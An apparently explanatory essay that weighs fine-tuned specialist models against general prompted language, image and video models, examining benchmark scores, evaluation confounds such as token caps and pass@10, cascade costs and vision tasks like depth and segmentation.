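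Something similar happened with the terrorism data, where one of the nine labels is "Unknown". Meher's prompt said to use it for vague or unclear descriptions, but this didn't tell the models when the database's own coders would choose it. These are the F1 scores for some of the labels:

| Label | ConfliBERT | Confli-mBERT | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Kidnapping | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
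| Armed assault | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Hijacking | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Unknown | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

Gemini matched the specialized models on bombings, which reports describe in obvious words, but failed almost completely on the label "Unknown". That label covers about 11% of incidents in the full test set, and ConfliBERT identified 55% of them. If Gemini missed almost all of them, this label accounts for about 6 of the 14 points between the two models. Gemini's average F1 on the other eight labels is 0.67, below ConfliBERT's 0.72 but above the averages of the other two fine-tuned models. This comparison is rough because the average gives rare attacks as much weight as bombings, and the sample had only eight hijackings.

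Walmart's experience was much the same. Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026), in *Best of Both Worlds*, sorted survey comments into 16 topics with a fine-tuned RoBERTa and with GPT-3.5. They then examined 100 comments that RoBERTa had right and GPT-3.5 had wrong. Their examples, which they paraphrased, include these:

| Comment | GPT-3.5's answer | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| "Train on the equipment" | Equipment | Development |
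| "Snack" | No complaint | Benefits |
| "Info on hours in the assigned dept" | Communicate | Shifts |

A person new to Walmart could easily make the same mistakes as GPT-3.5. In 42% of the sampled errors, the model chose a more general topic than the annotators did.

A task-specific model can also exploit regularities in a dataset that have little to do with understanding. In CoNLL04, one of the relation datasets, the types of the two names fully determine the answer, so a lookup table using only those types would score 100%. The fine-tuned RoBERTa also scored 100%, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.926 F1.

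The small models in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* had learned their label lists so well that repeating the list in the prompt lowered their scores by 3.2 points on average. They also applied one dataset's labeling conventions to another. One model produced "inception", a label it had learned from a different dataset, when the correct label was "org:founded".

Mastercard's prompts contained detailed rules, such as that a product name directly after a brand belongs to the merchant's name, but the untuned 4-billion-weight model still scored only 75.8%. The model may have been too small to follow the rules, or the rules may have left too much out (one instruction was to make a best guess when unsure). Testing a leading general model would help to separate these explanations.

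The value of such a lead depends on who wrote the labels. If the shop's refunds team handles every message filed under "refunds", a model needs to follow the staff's filing habits. Matching the labels matters less when they only approximate what a user wants. GPT-4o wrote the labels for PG-Fiction, a dataset of relations between characters in novels. The best literary specialist scored 0.749 on it and GPT-5.4 scored 0.324, so the specialist had partly learned to imitate GPT-4o. On Biographical, which has human labels, the same specialist led by only 0.917 to 0.832. About 23% of the Biographical test examples also appeared in the training data, but removing them barely changed the lead.

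### Were the general models at their best?

Several of these comparisons set strong task-specific models against general models that were cheap, old or restricted. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the low-cost models in their makers' ranges. The GPT-3.5 model in Walmart's comparison was several generations out of date by 2026. GPT-5.4 was much stronger, but it ran with its default settings, so it wrote no reasoning before answering. Step-by-step reasoning had helped GPT-4 with financial calculations, though it might help less on a task where the model doesn't know the labelling conventions.

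Some of GPT-5.4's errors on the literary datasets were also formatting errors. About 13% of its outputs on those datasets matched none of the permitted labels, and the scoring required an exact match. Software that restricts a model to the permitted labels would prevent such outputs.

A less obvious problem with the terrorism study is that its prompt required the general models to assign the attack types probabilities that added up to 1. The fine-tuned Confli-mBERT could give each type a separate probability, and any type above 0.5 counted as an answer. Meher gives no cut-off for the prompted models. If it was also 0.5, a general model could never name two types for the same attack. One solved example in the prompt, a hotel siege, gives three types probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so a 0.5 cut-off would have rejected all three.

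It is also unclear whether the prompt included solved examples. The main text says it had none, but the appendix prints five and says every model received them. If the appendix is right, the test was few-shot, and the task-specific models' win is a little more impressive than the paper suggests.

The specialist also cost less if the labels are not counted. Meher puts the computing cost of fine-tuning at $5 to $15 and the cost of running three commercial models over the whole database at nearly $150. The database's staff had already produced the labels over many years, but anyone starting a new task would have to pay for them.

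### A cap of 1,024 tokens

The strangest scores come from Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, a study of continual reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on one task after another. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on text puzzles and one with 7 billion on picture puzzles. Their method mixes prompts from earlier tasks into the training on each new one. They then compared the results with much larger models that had no training on these puzzles:

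| Puzzles | Small model before training | Small model after training | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: algorithms | 17.5% | 63.3% | 53.7% | 77.7% |
| Text: algebra | 43.2% | 90.4% | 84.0% | 94.8% |
| Pictures: quantities | 24.8% | 37.2% | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| Pictures: spatial | 24.1% | 32.5% | 19.9% | 0.8% |
| Pictures: positions | 28.7% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 8.6% |

GPT-5.5 won on both kinds of text puzzle. It seems to have done far worse on picture puzzles, scoring 0.8% on the spatial ones. Failing to see the pattern wouldn't alone explain that score, because each puzzle has four options and random guessing would earn about 25%. If GPT-5.5 guessed at random whenever it gave a valid answer, it gave valid answers to only about 3% of the spatial puzzles.

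The likely explanation is the limit of 1,024 tokens on each response. A model that reasons at length can reach the limit before it states an answer, and the puzzle is then marked wrong. Luo and colleagues show this happening to their own small model before training. It found the right way to measure three litres with a set of jugs, but kept rechecking the steps and reached the limit without giving its answer. Later in training it solved the same puzzle with much shorter reasoning, so part of what it learned was to finish within the limit.

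This doesn't prove that the cap caused GPT-5.5's low scores. GPT-5.5 did well on the text puzzles under the same cap, and an answer in the wrong format would also have scored zero. A rerun with a higher cap would show whether the cap was the cause. Until then, the picture scores are poor evidence that small trained models recognize patterns better than GPT-5.5.

The trained model's picture scores were also modest. Each test set contained at most about 150 to 280 puzzles, so the margin of error is 6 to 8 points either way, and the model's 33.2% on the position puzzles is barely distinguishable from guessing.

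### Fine-tuning on the wrong labels

Training a model on one annotator's labels can hurt its performance when a different annotator labels the test data. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) studied models that grade other models' answers from 1 to 5. They fine-tuned two sizes of Latxa, a version of Llama adapted to Basque, on 100,000 graded answers in English, Spanish and Basque. GPT models had produced the original grades.

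They used two tests. In one, GPT-4o had written answers to match each grade, much as in the training data. In the other, people had graded the answers. The scores below are correlations with the correct grades in English, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking and spacing and 0 is no relationship:

| Model | Test | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | Similar to the training data | 0.526 | 0.841 |
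| 8 billion weights | Graded by people | 0.301 | 0.393 |
| 70 billion weights | Similar to the training data | 0.803 | 0.900 |
| 70 billion weights | Graded by people | 0.594 | 0.440 |

On data similar to its training data, the small tuned model was about level with GPT-5.2, which scored 0.844. On the human grades, fine-tuning still helped the small model but hurt the large one, in Spanish and Basque as well as English. GPT-5.2 did best there without fine-tuning, at 0.684. The paper's tables give different zero-shot scores for the large model on this test (another lists 0.524 in English), but fine-tuning lowered its score in all three languages on either set of figures.

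With each round of training, the large model gave more answers the top grade of 5. It got slightly better at judging conciseness and readability but worse at judging logic and factual accuracy. Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that the small model needed the extra training, whereas the large one could already grade answers and became overconfident with more training. They recommend using a large model zero-shot when the only available training data comes from another domain.

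If the shop has no labelled messages of its own, a classifier trained on another shop's messages may do worse than a good prompt. Its accuracy can drop steeply, as it did for the statistical model that was trained on general text and then used to find names in financial agreements.

### Sending only the hard cases to a large model

A business with labels doesn't have to choose one kind of model for every message. In a *cascade*, a small specialist handles each message first and reports how confident it is. If its confidence is below a set threshold, the software sends the message to a large general model instead. With the symbols from the break-even calculation, and p as the share of messages sent on, the running cost is

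cost per message = c_s + p × c_g

At the shop's illustrative prices, forwarding a tenth of the messages to the general model would cost an average of $0.0001 + 0.1 × $0.002 = $0.0003 per message, compared with $0.002 for using the general model every time.

Mathur and colleagues combined RoBERTa and GPT-3.5 to assign topics to Walmart's survey comments. They trained RoBERTa on 21,000 labelled comments and tested it on about 10,000 others. When RoBERTa's most likely topic had a probability below 0.5, the system used GPT-3.5's topic instead.

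| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, instruction only | 79% |
| GPT-3.5, best prompt | 83% |
| RoBERTa | 96% |
| RoBERTa, with GPT-3.5 for uncertain cases | 97.5% |

The cascade cost 4.4% as much to run as GPT-3.5 alone and was more accurate than RoBERTa, even though GPT-3.5 was much weaker than RoBERTa overall. If RoBERTa's running cost was negligible, about 4.4% of the comments went to GPT-3.5. The cascade gained 1.5 points over RoBERTa across all comments. If F1 is treated as accuracy, GPT-3.5 was about 34 percentage points more accurate than RoBERTa on the comments it received (1.5 / 4.4 = 0.34), so the two models evidently made mistakes on different comments.

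The saving leaves out an estimated $11,000 for labelling. With a good prompt and 20 comments in each request, GPT-3.5 cost only around $4.50 for 10,000 comments. (Requests of 50 comments cost even less, but 41.5% of the comments then got no answer.) Lower running costs alone would take about 26 million comments to cover the labelling cost. Fewer mistakes would cover it much sooner, after about 1.4 million comments at five cents per mistake, the figure in the shop example.

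A newer general model would change the comparison, since it would probably make fewer mistakes alone and would also handle the uncertain cases better. The cascade's speed may still make it the better choice when there is a lot of text to process. RoBERTa sorted the 10,000 comments in 12 minutes on one modest GPU, while GPT-3.5 took nearly six hours when it received them one at a time.

A cascade can only fix mistakes that the small specialist model makes with low confidence. If that model has learned a shortcut, as BERT did with overlapping words, it may give wrong answers with high confidence, and those inputs never reach the larger model. Staff can look for such cases by checking a random sample of the high-confidence answers.

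Mathur and colleagues also propose using general models to help write the training labels, which would reduce the largest cost in their system. The small model would then learn the general model's labelling tendencies along with its knowledge. In the shop's case, it would learn to label the broken mug as "late delivery" unless staff corrected those labels before training.

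## Is the same pattern appearing in vision and other fields?

The same pattern is partly appearing in vision and speech. Broadly trained models in these fields trailed the best specialists on the specialists' own tests but held up better on other data. Image and video generators can now attempt many vision tasks from a prompt, and some extra training made one competitive with leading specialists in 2026. But specialists are still hundreds of times faster at some vision tasks, and speed matters more when processing a stream of camera images than when processing a customer's message.

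### CLIP and Whisper

OpenAI tried to repeat GPT-3's success with images within a year. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained a model called CLIP on 400 million pictures from the web, each paired with a piece of text. CLIP has one network that turns a picture into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. During training, the networks received 32,768 pairs at a time and had to work out which text belonged to which picture. Training raised this score for the true pairs and lowered it for the rest:

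similarity = (I · T) / (|I| |T|)

Here, I is the picture's list of numbers and T is the text's. A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction.

This turns any list of labels into a classifier. If the online shop wants to sort customers' photos of damaged goods, it can write labels such as "a broken mug" and "a torn shirt", and CLIP will pick the one that best matches each photo, without anyone having to label photos first.

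On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photos, CLIP got about 76% right zero-shot, compared with 11.5% for a zero-shot attempt from 2017. CLIP's score matched that of ResNet-50, an influential earlier network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures. But the best specialist scored 88.4%, and CLIP's developers estimated that CLIP would need about 1,000 times as much computation to match the best specialists overall.

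CLIP stayed much more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of pictures than specialist models with the same ImageNet score. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet raised that score by 9.2 points but did not improve its average accuracy on the same objects in seven other image collections, so the extra training seems to have taught it more about ImageNet than about the objects.

OpenAI found something similar with speech. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the web, when a typical academic dataset had about 1,000 hours. The usual measure is the word error rate:

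word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript

On clean recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of people reading aloud, the best specialist model had an error rate of 1.4%, compared with 5.8% for people. Whisper, a general model, did not match the specialist's result. But on other recordings, specialists trained on LibriSpeech made about twice as many errors as people, and Whisper made 55.2% fewer errors than a specialist with a similar LibriSpeech score.

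Radford and colleagues argue that the LibriSpeech test measures different skills in people and in specialist models. A person usually takes it without practice, while a specialist model has trained on many recordings of the same kind.

Whisper is a weaker parallel to GPT-3 than CLIP is, because it handles only a few speech tasks and was trained on transcripts, which are a form of labelled data. Its scores also depend on software that removes differences in spelling and punctuation before counting errors, which cut the error rate by up to half on several datasets. The researchers developed this software by looking for cases where the standard error measure penalised Whisper unfairly, so it may suit Whisper's style better than other models'.

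### What Veo 3 did from a prompt

In September 2025, Wiedemer and colleagues went much further and predicted that video generators would replace most specialised vision models once the generators became cheap and reliable enough. They tested Veo 3, a Google model that makes an eight-second video from a starting picture and an instruction. To find the edges in a photo, for example, they asked Veo to turn the edges into black outlines while everything else faded away, then read the result from one frame of the video.

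They generated 18,384 videos in all. Of these, 744 came from 62 varied tasks with 12 attempts at each, which the researchers judged themselves:

| Task | Successes in 12 attempts |
|---|---|
| Sharpen a blurred photo | 12 |
| Outline the edges in a photo | 11 |
| Solve a 4 × 4 sudoku | 8 |
| Cover each object in a different colour | 4 |
| Show how to roll a burrito | 3 |
| Colour a black-and-white photo | 1 |
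| Pop numbered bubbles in order | 1 |

The researchers counted any success rate above zero as a sign that the model had the ability, which is a generous standard. Veo's service uses a language model to rewrite prompts, and they thought the sudoku solutions probably came from that language model. They checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that can read images, could not reliably solve the mazes, symmetry puzzles and a robot navigation task from the picture alone.

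The researchers used the other videos to measure performance more formally on seven tasks: edge detection, separating objects, extracting and counting animals, image editing, mazes, symmetry and visual analogies. On edge detection, Veo 3 scored 0.77, against 0.90 for a specialist model. Some of Veo 3's errors were real edges, such as leaves and the outlines of tyres, that the people who labelled the photos hadn't traced. A specialist trained on their labels would learn to leave those edges out, just as a text classifier learns how the shop's staff file messages.

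Veo 3 solved 78% of the 5 × 5 mazes, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. Both models did worse than guessing on analogies that involved rotating or reflecting an object. Rewording the prompt changed Veo 3's score on the symmetry puzzles by up to 64 percentage points.

### The best of ten attempts

The edge and maze scores take the best of ten attempts, a measure called pass@10. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

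pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

This can give guessing a high score. In the animal-counting task, each picture held between one and nine animals, so a single random guess would be right 11% of the time, and ten guesses would include the right number 69% of the time. Veo 3's best score of 93% is still well above that 69%, but the margin is much smaller than it first appears.

The maze score is similarly hard to interpret. Veo 3 solved 78% of the mazes when given ten attempts at each, so its success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 14% to 78%. It would be 14% if all the mazes were equally difficult, and 78% if Veo 3 always solved some mazes and never solved the others.

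Ten attempts are useful when someone can tell which one is right. A simple program can check whether a path through a maze crosses a wall, but it can't pick out the best edge map without the correct answer to compare against. For separating objects, Wiedemer and colleagues report a score of 0.74 that also uses the best frame of each video. Ten videos contain 1,920 frames, and a user wouldn't know which to choose. Veo 3 also trailed a specialist model even though the test was easy, with 50 photos of one to three large objects each.

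### The comparison with GPT-3

Wiedemer and colleagues accept that Veo 3 trails specialists on many tasks, but point out that GPT-3 did too and that general language models spread anyway. They expect the same in vision because Veo 3 was much better than Veo 2, which Google had announced only five months earlier, and because Veo 3's scores kept rising as the number of attempts went from one to ten. They therefore think further training and more computation per answer would improve Veo 3.

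The first reason is stronger, although it rests on only two models. GPT-3's eight sizes, all trained on the same text, gave much firmer evidence that larger models would do better. The second reason is weaker evidence than it seems, because the best of ten attempts can never be worse than the first. The improvement with ten attempts does show that Veo sometimes produces a better answer than its first, but someone still has to recognise it.

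All nine researchers worked for Google DeepMind, which develops Veo, so they had an interest in the prediction being right. But they published their prompts and a set of failures, including one in which Veo couldn't plan how to move a sofa through a small door.

*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen et al., 2025) provided an independent test a month later. Its benchmark, MME-CoF, has 59 prompts in 12 categories, including geometry, physics, charts and medical images. Six video models each made six videos per prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them from 0 to 4 on five criteria. OpenAI's Sora 2 had the highest average, 1.72, and the main version of Veo 3 scored 1.45.

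Even those averages overstate how well the models did the tasks, because they include criteria such as how steady the picture is. For following instructions, no model averaged more than 0.59. Veo 3 could find a large, distinct object in a scene, but when it was asked to count objects, they often moved or changed. When asked to zoom in on a medical scan, it distorted the organs.

MME-CoF mainly tests reasoning, so it doesn't contradict Veo's better results at sharpening photos or finding edges. It is also small, with at most seven prompts in a category, and another model grades the outputs. Guo and colleagues included no task-specific models, so their results show that the video models were unreliable but not how large the performance gap was.

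### Showing a video model what to do

GPT-3 often did much better with solved examples in its prompt, and video models can now use them too. In November 2026, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *Video models are in-context learners*, tested Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance. One task used an invented rule for changing the red, green and blue values of every pixel, which run from 0 to 255:

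new red = 255 − blue

new green = green

new blue = (red + 128) mod 256

For example, an orange pixel with values (255, 165, 0) becomes (255, 165, 127). The prompt explained the rule in words, but without examples Omni's answers were usually further from the correct picture than the unaltered original was. For still images, adding one solved example reduced the error in 31 of 32 prompt layouts, and four examples did better than one in 28 of them.

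The researchers then tried eight more familiar vision and reasoning tasks. Examples helped a lot with marking people's joints, following an object through a video and mapping *surface normals*, the directions in which surfaces face. These maps use colours for directions, and a single example shows which colour means what. Gains on reasoning were less consistent, and extra examples sometimes hurt because the models mixed up parts of different examples.

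This removes one difference between video models and GPT-3, but Hochlehnert and colleagues say the models don't yet rival specialists. The study also isn't independent of the Veo paper, because its researchers also worked at Google DeepMind and three of the six had worked on that paper.

### Instruction tuning for images

Wiedemer and colleagues compared Veo 3 to a language model that hadn't yet had instruction tuning. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (April 2026), Gabeur, Long and colleagues at Google added a similar stage to the image generator Nano Banana Pro. They continued training it on its usual data, with a small share of vision exercises mixed in, and called the result Vision Banana. For example, the model might have to colour every skateboard pure yellow, so that a program can read the answer from the colours.

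Most of the tests below measure *intersection over union*, the area that the predicted and correct shapes share divided by the total area they cover together. The SA-Co/Gold score combines how well a model finds the right objects with how well it decides whether they are present. Higher scores are better on every test.

| Test | Vision Banana | Best rival not trained on the test's data | Best specialist trained on the test's data |
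|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes: labelling street scenes | 69.9 | 65.2 | 84.2 |
| RefCOCOg: finding an object from a description | 73.8 | 73.4 | 83.8 |
| ReasonSeg: finding an object by reasoning | 79.3 | 77.0 | 65.0 |
| SA-Co/Gold: marking every object of a named kind | 47.5 | 24.6 | 61.2 |

The middle column of the first three rows shows Meta's SAM 3, a leading specialist in marking objects. Vision Banana beat it in all three, though by only 0.4 points on RefCOCOg. SAM 3 won clearly on SA-Co/Gold, where it had trained on the same collection. For the last two tests, Vision Banana also used a Gemini language model to interpret the question or determine whether the object was in the picture.

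This is the best evidence so far for the comparison with language models. After the extra training, the generator still made and edited pictures about as well as the original model. People preferred its new pictures to the original's 53.5% of the time and its edits 47.8% of the time. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) gives an open recipe for applying the approach to publicly available generators, and the resulting models beat Vision Banana on Cityscapes.

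But "zero-shot" has changed its meaning here, as it did for language models. Vision Banana was trained on the same kinds of task it was tested on, but with different images. Google's FLAN researchers had set a harder test by leaving whole groups of tasks out of training. Vision Banana makes still images, so its success doesn't show that video models will be the ones to replace specialists.

### Answers have to line up with the picture

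A language model sorting messages by topic can word its answer in many ways as long as it ends with the right topic, but a vision model may have to put thousands of pixels in the right place. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (Di, Wang and Xie, 2026) found that this requirement ruled out some generators entirely. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and GPT-Image-1.5 returned the right kind of picture but redrew the scene, so the objects were no longer in their original positions. Seedream 4.5 produced no usable masks, which are black-and-white pictures that mark where an object is.

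Some low scores were due to the prompt. GPT-Image-2 scored 24.6 on one test when the prompt specified only which object to segment, and 52.5 when it also asked for the object in white and the rest in black. Better wording didn't help with surface normals, which no generator could draw correctly from a prompt. Vision Banana could draw them after its extra training, with an average error of 18.9 degrees, compared with 19.6 for the leading specialist.

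Distances have to be precise too. If asked for a depth map, a generator draws near things bright and far things dark, but the brightness doesn't correspond to any number of metres. Di and colleagues used the correct answer to find the best scale s and shift t for each picture:

distance ≈ s × brightness + t

Even with this help, Nano Banana Pro's average error on indoor photos was 12.3% of the true distance, compared with 4.5% for the specialist Depth Anything V2. A robot wouldn't have the true distances needed for this fitting.

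Vision Banana learned a colour code for actual distances. With d in metres, a point's position on the colour scale is

position = 1 − 1 / (1 + d/10)²

An object one metre away is 17% of the way along the scale, one at 10 metres is at 75%, and one at 100 metres is at 99%, so the scale is most precise for nearby objects. On four datasets, Vision Banana's distance estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance for an average of 92.9% of pixels, compared with 91.8% for Depth Anything 3. On nuScenes, a set of driving scenes, its score was 64%, compared with 84% for a specialist model.

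### Price and speed

Wiedemer and colleagues expect video generation to become cheaper, as language models have. They cite Epoch AI's price trends, but those are for text, and later estimates for text were mostly lower. Gabeur and colleagues say that image generators cost much more to run than small specialist models.

Di and colleagues measured speed and memory use on a single NVIDIA H800, a data-centre processor. Depth Anything V2 processed 828 images a minute and used 3.5 gigabytes of memory, while Qwen-Edit, an image generator whose training included depth examples, processed 1.5 images a minute and used 62 gigabytes. Qwen-Edit was nearly as accurate indoors and more accurate on street scenes.

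At that rate the model takes 40 seconds to process an image, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels more than half a kilometre in that time. A faster connection to a data centre wouldn't help, because the delay is in the model. The shop can wait 40 seconds for an assessment of a broken mug, but a car's distance from the next vehicle has to be measured much faster than that.

The speed ratio is about 550 to 1. Generators would catch up in roughly three to four years if they became 5 to 10 times more efficient every year and the specialist didn't improve. Cheaper processors wouldn't narrow the ratio, since the specialist can run on them too, but they could make the generator cheap enough that the difference no longer matters for occasional use.

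The cost also depends heavily on the number of images. Suppose a generated image costs 4 cents, both models are equally accurate, and the shop's other costs are the same as in the earlier break-even example. The specialist then becomes cheaper after about 120,000 images. A shop that checks 100 customer photos a day would take more than three years to reach that number, while a camera recording 30 frames a second would take 67 minutes.

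Some specialist systems are slow too. To find an object from a complicated description, Di and colleagues paired SAM 3 with a language model that reasoned about the request. These pairs processed only 2.1 to 2.6 images a minute, so a generator would not be much slower.

### Tasks without labelled pictures

GPT-3's early customers mostly wanted writing and ideas, and they had no specialist model to use instead. Image generators have a similar advantage when people want new pictures or edits. But good specialist models already exist for measuring distance and marking objects, and some, such as SAM 3, can look for whatever a short phrase names without needing new labels for each kind of object. A general model therefore saves a vision developer less labelling than GPT-3 saved a developer of text software.

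General models look better when the pictures are unusual. Di and colleagues compared Nano Banana Pro, with no extra training, against several specialist systems on samples of 500 images from each test. Scores are average intersection over union:

| Test | Nano Banana Pro | Best specialist system |
|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO: everyday photos, simple descriptions | 70.7 | 79.4 |
| ReasonSeg: descriptions that need reasoning | 70.2 | 62.5 |
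| DRAM: paintings | 81.8 | 75.5 |
| Manga109: Japanese comics | 55.9 | 18.0 |

The specialist that scored highest on RefCOCO had trained on data from that benchmark. On comics, for which few developers would have had labelled pictures to train on, the general model, Nano Banana Pro, scored three times as high as any specialist. Google hasn't disclosed the model's training data, but it is unlikely to have included many comics with every object marked.

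The lead on reasoning is less secure. Gabeur and colleagues paired SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a different language model from those in Di's comparison, and got 77.0 on ReasonSeg. The two studies used different procedures, but the specialist's result depends on which language model interprets the question.

A different model did best at counting objects. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a language model that reads images and answers in words, was off by 4.4 objects on average. The best image generator, which had to paint a red dot on each object, was off by 7.3, and a counting specialist was off by 16.7. On such tasks, a language model may be the general model that replaces a specialist.

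### Genomics, satellite images and time series

Broad pre-training has had less success with some scientific data. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (2024) compared foundation models for DNA sequences, satellite images and *time series*, such as a shop's daily sales, with simpler models trained directly on each task. The foundation models did not outperform the simpler ones in any of the three fields. For satellite images, ordinary image networks with small changes matched the best foundation models.

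The time-series result is the most striking, because the winner was a very old method. An autoregressive model predicts the next value from a weighted sum of earlier ones:

xₜ = c + a₁xₜ₋₁ + a₂xₜ₋₂ + … + aₖxₜ₋ₖ

Here xₜ might be today's sales, and training chooses the constant c and the weights a₁ to aₖ. When the researchers let the model use a long history and fitted it on a modern processor, it forecast better than every open-source foundation model they tested. The whole procedure also ran 3.5 times as fast as fine-tuning any of those models once.

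The study shows how a weak baseline can make a general model look better than it is. Pre-training should help most when labels are scarce, but even then only one foundation model beat the supervised models on satellite images, one on time series and two on DNA. The study dates from November 2024, so its rankings can't show which approach leads in 2026.

One possible reason is that web text contains many completed tasks, and web pictures often have captions. A DNA sequence doesn't come with a description of what it does, and a sales record doesn't include the reason sales fell.
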